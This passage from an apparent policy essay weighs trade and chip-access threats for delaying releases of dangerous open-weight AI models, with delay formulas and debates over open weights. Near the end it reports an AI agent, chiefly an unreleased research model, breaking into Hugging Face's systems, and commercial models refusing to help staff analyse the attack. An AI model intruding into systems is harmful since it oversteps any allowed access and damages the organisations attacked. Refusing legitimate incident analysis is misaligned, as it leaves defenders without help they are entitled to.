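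That reassurance is weaker for everyone else. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 Nvidia H100 chips at about $500,000 in 2025, so 64 would have cost about $2 million, a hundredth of the cost of training a leading model. Renting 64 of the newer B300 chips cost about $460 an hour in late November 2026. Developers often publish smaller versions too, as DeepSeek did with R1. A release therefore makes a model available to many groups that could never have trained it themselves, including some with no trade that anyone could withhold.

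### The value of a delay

Even a threat that only postpones a release may be useful, if defenders use the time. Commey works out the chance that a chosen group of defenders, given early access to a model, has protection in place before attackers get an equivalent model and before the public release:

chance = [μ / (μ + λ)] × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the yearly rate at which defenders act, λ is the yearly rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ is the length of the delay in years. In Commey's main illustration, defenders need about five months on average (μ = 2.5) and attackers need a little over a year (λ = 0.95). A six-month delay gives the defenders a 60 per cent chance of being ready first, and a one-year delay gives them a 70 per cent chance.

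If the defenders need two years on average and the attackers three months, a one-year delay gives the defenders an 11 per cent chance of finishing first, and a longer delay would barely improve it. The members would bear the burden of a trade threat for almost no benefit. These speeds are assumptions, and Commey stresses that nobody has yet measured the real ones.

Other developers also limit how long a delay can last. Open models have been catching up with closed ones. Britain's AI Security Institute put their lag in cyber capabilities at six to ten months for 2025, and its July 2026 estimate was shorter. If the members deter one developer, another may publish a similar model within months, so the members need to deter most of the leading developers to gain much time.

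Growing computing power shortens the available time further. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development between a leader and a follower that is six months behind. The follower at first learns mostly from the leader's advances, so it would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated as soon as the leader stopped. After two years of the pause, with both countries still adding chips, it would need less than six months. These figures come from a scenario about secret development, but members watching a holdout would face a similar problem. The more chips the holdout had, the less time members would have between noticing a dangerous training run and seeing the weights online.

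### Setting the conditions in advance

Many of these difficulties arise because the members act after a model is released. They could instead make access to chips and services depend on how a country handles its developers' unpublished models. A government would have to pass a law on dangerous releases, inspect its developers and report large training runs before its companies could buy chips or rent services. If it later weakened the law or turned inspectors away, it would lose access before its developers had published a dangerous model.

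A waiting period would help too. Moonshot opened hosted access to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July, which gave other governments eleven days to react. In 2019, OpenAI waited 264 days after announcing GPT-2 to publish the weights of the largest version, while Meta and DeepSeek published the weights of Llama 3.1 and R1 on the day they announced them. An agreement could require several months between testing and publication, so that members could examine a model and make their threat before the weights were published.

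The threat would be larger if members supplied computing power that they could withdraw. A ban on new chips leaves a country with all the chips it already owns, but members can end a rental the same day. Gomes describes chips that need a renewable licence and slow down or stop when it runs out. With these chips, the country could also lose the use of computers it already owns, which increases L. Gomes would require several parties to approve any shutdown, because a single government with that power could abuse it. Even allies might refuse to buy chips that someone else can switch off, and the millions of chips already in use have no such controls.

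Even when conditions are set in advance, a developer that has finished its model could decide that publishing the weights is worth losing all future access. That decision would be harder for a company that rents computers from the members and still needs those computers to serve its customers.

### Does restricting open models make people less safe?

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes mainly argues that restrictions may displace danger instead of reducing it, by driving people to tools and chips that regulators cannot see. Gomes expects less of this if governments offer monitored, subsidised cloud access in place of the open model, but would prefer to allow wide distribution of weights and build the controls into the chips that run them.

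In a 2025 survey by the research company Gartner, 69 per cent of organisations suspected or knew that their employees were using prohibited AI tools. Bans on popular tools are hard to enforce. But those tools were already available to the public, so the survey is weak evidence about bans on models that nobody has published. An agreement that covered only the most dangerous new models would also leave millions of open models available, so most people would not need a banned one.

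Gomes also compares weights with encryption software, which the American government tried and failed to keep from spreading abroad in the 1990s. The comparison is convincing once a model is public, because anyone can copy either kind of file. It is less convincing before then, because a good programmer could write encryption software from published mathematics, while recreating a leading model takes a great deal of money and computing power.

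The proposed alternative also has a weakness, because older chips without built-in controls would stay in use for years. Gomes acknowledges this but points out that the Montreal Protocol allowed a long transition too. That was workable for CFCs because each year's cut helped regardless of earlier emissions. But a dangerous model published during the transition would run on the older chips from the first day, and nobody could withdraw it, even after new chips had replaced them.

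A stronger argument for open weights is that restrictions may hold back defenders more than attackers. A state or a rich criminal group can steal a model or find a substitute, while a small hospital or a volunteer programmer often cannot. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. The company's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, which refused because the evidence contained real attack commands. The staff then completed the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model running on their own computers. An unreleased OpenAI research model was mainly responsible for the attack, so keeping weights closed had not prevented it.

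Responders need a model they can run themselves, but it doesn't have to be available for everyone to download. Commey suggests giving critical organisations an approved private copy, or an emergency mode in which a provider relaxes its refusals for identified responders. Commey compared four release policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards came out best in 44 per cent of them, early access for defenders followed by public release in 31 per cent, permanently controlled access in 18 per cent and open weights with minimal restrictions in 7 per cent. These shares depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not the probabilities that each policy is best. They suggest that a treaty should be able to allow a model's weights to be released once defenders are ready, and that a permanent ban on release needs a special justification.

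Gomes accepts that limits can reduce real risks when a model has extreme capabilities. An agreement that restricted only such models and offered monitored access instead would therefore meet much of the paper's objection. The worry about dependence would remain, because members would be threatening to cut off the models that other countries relied on.
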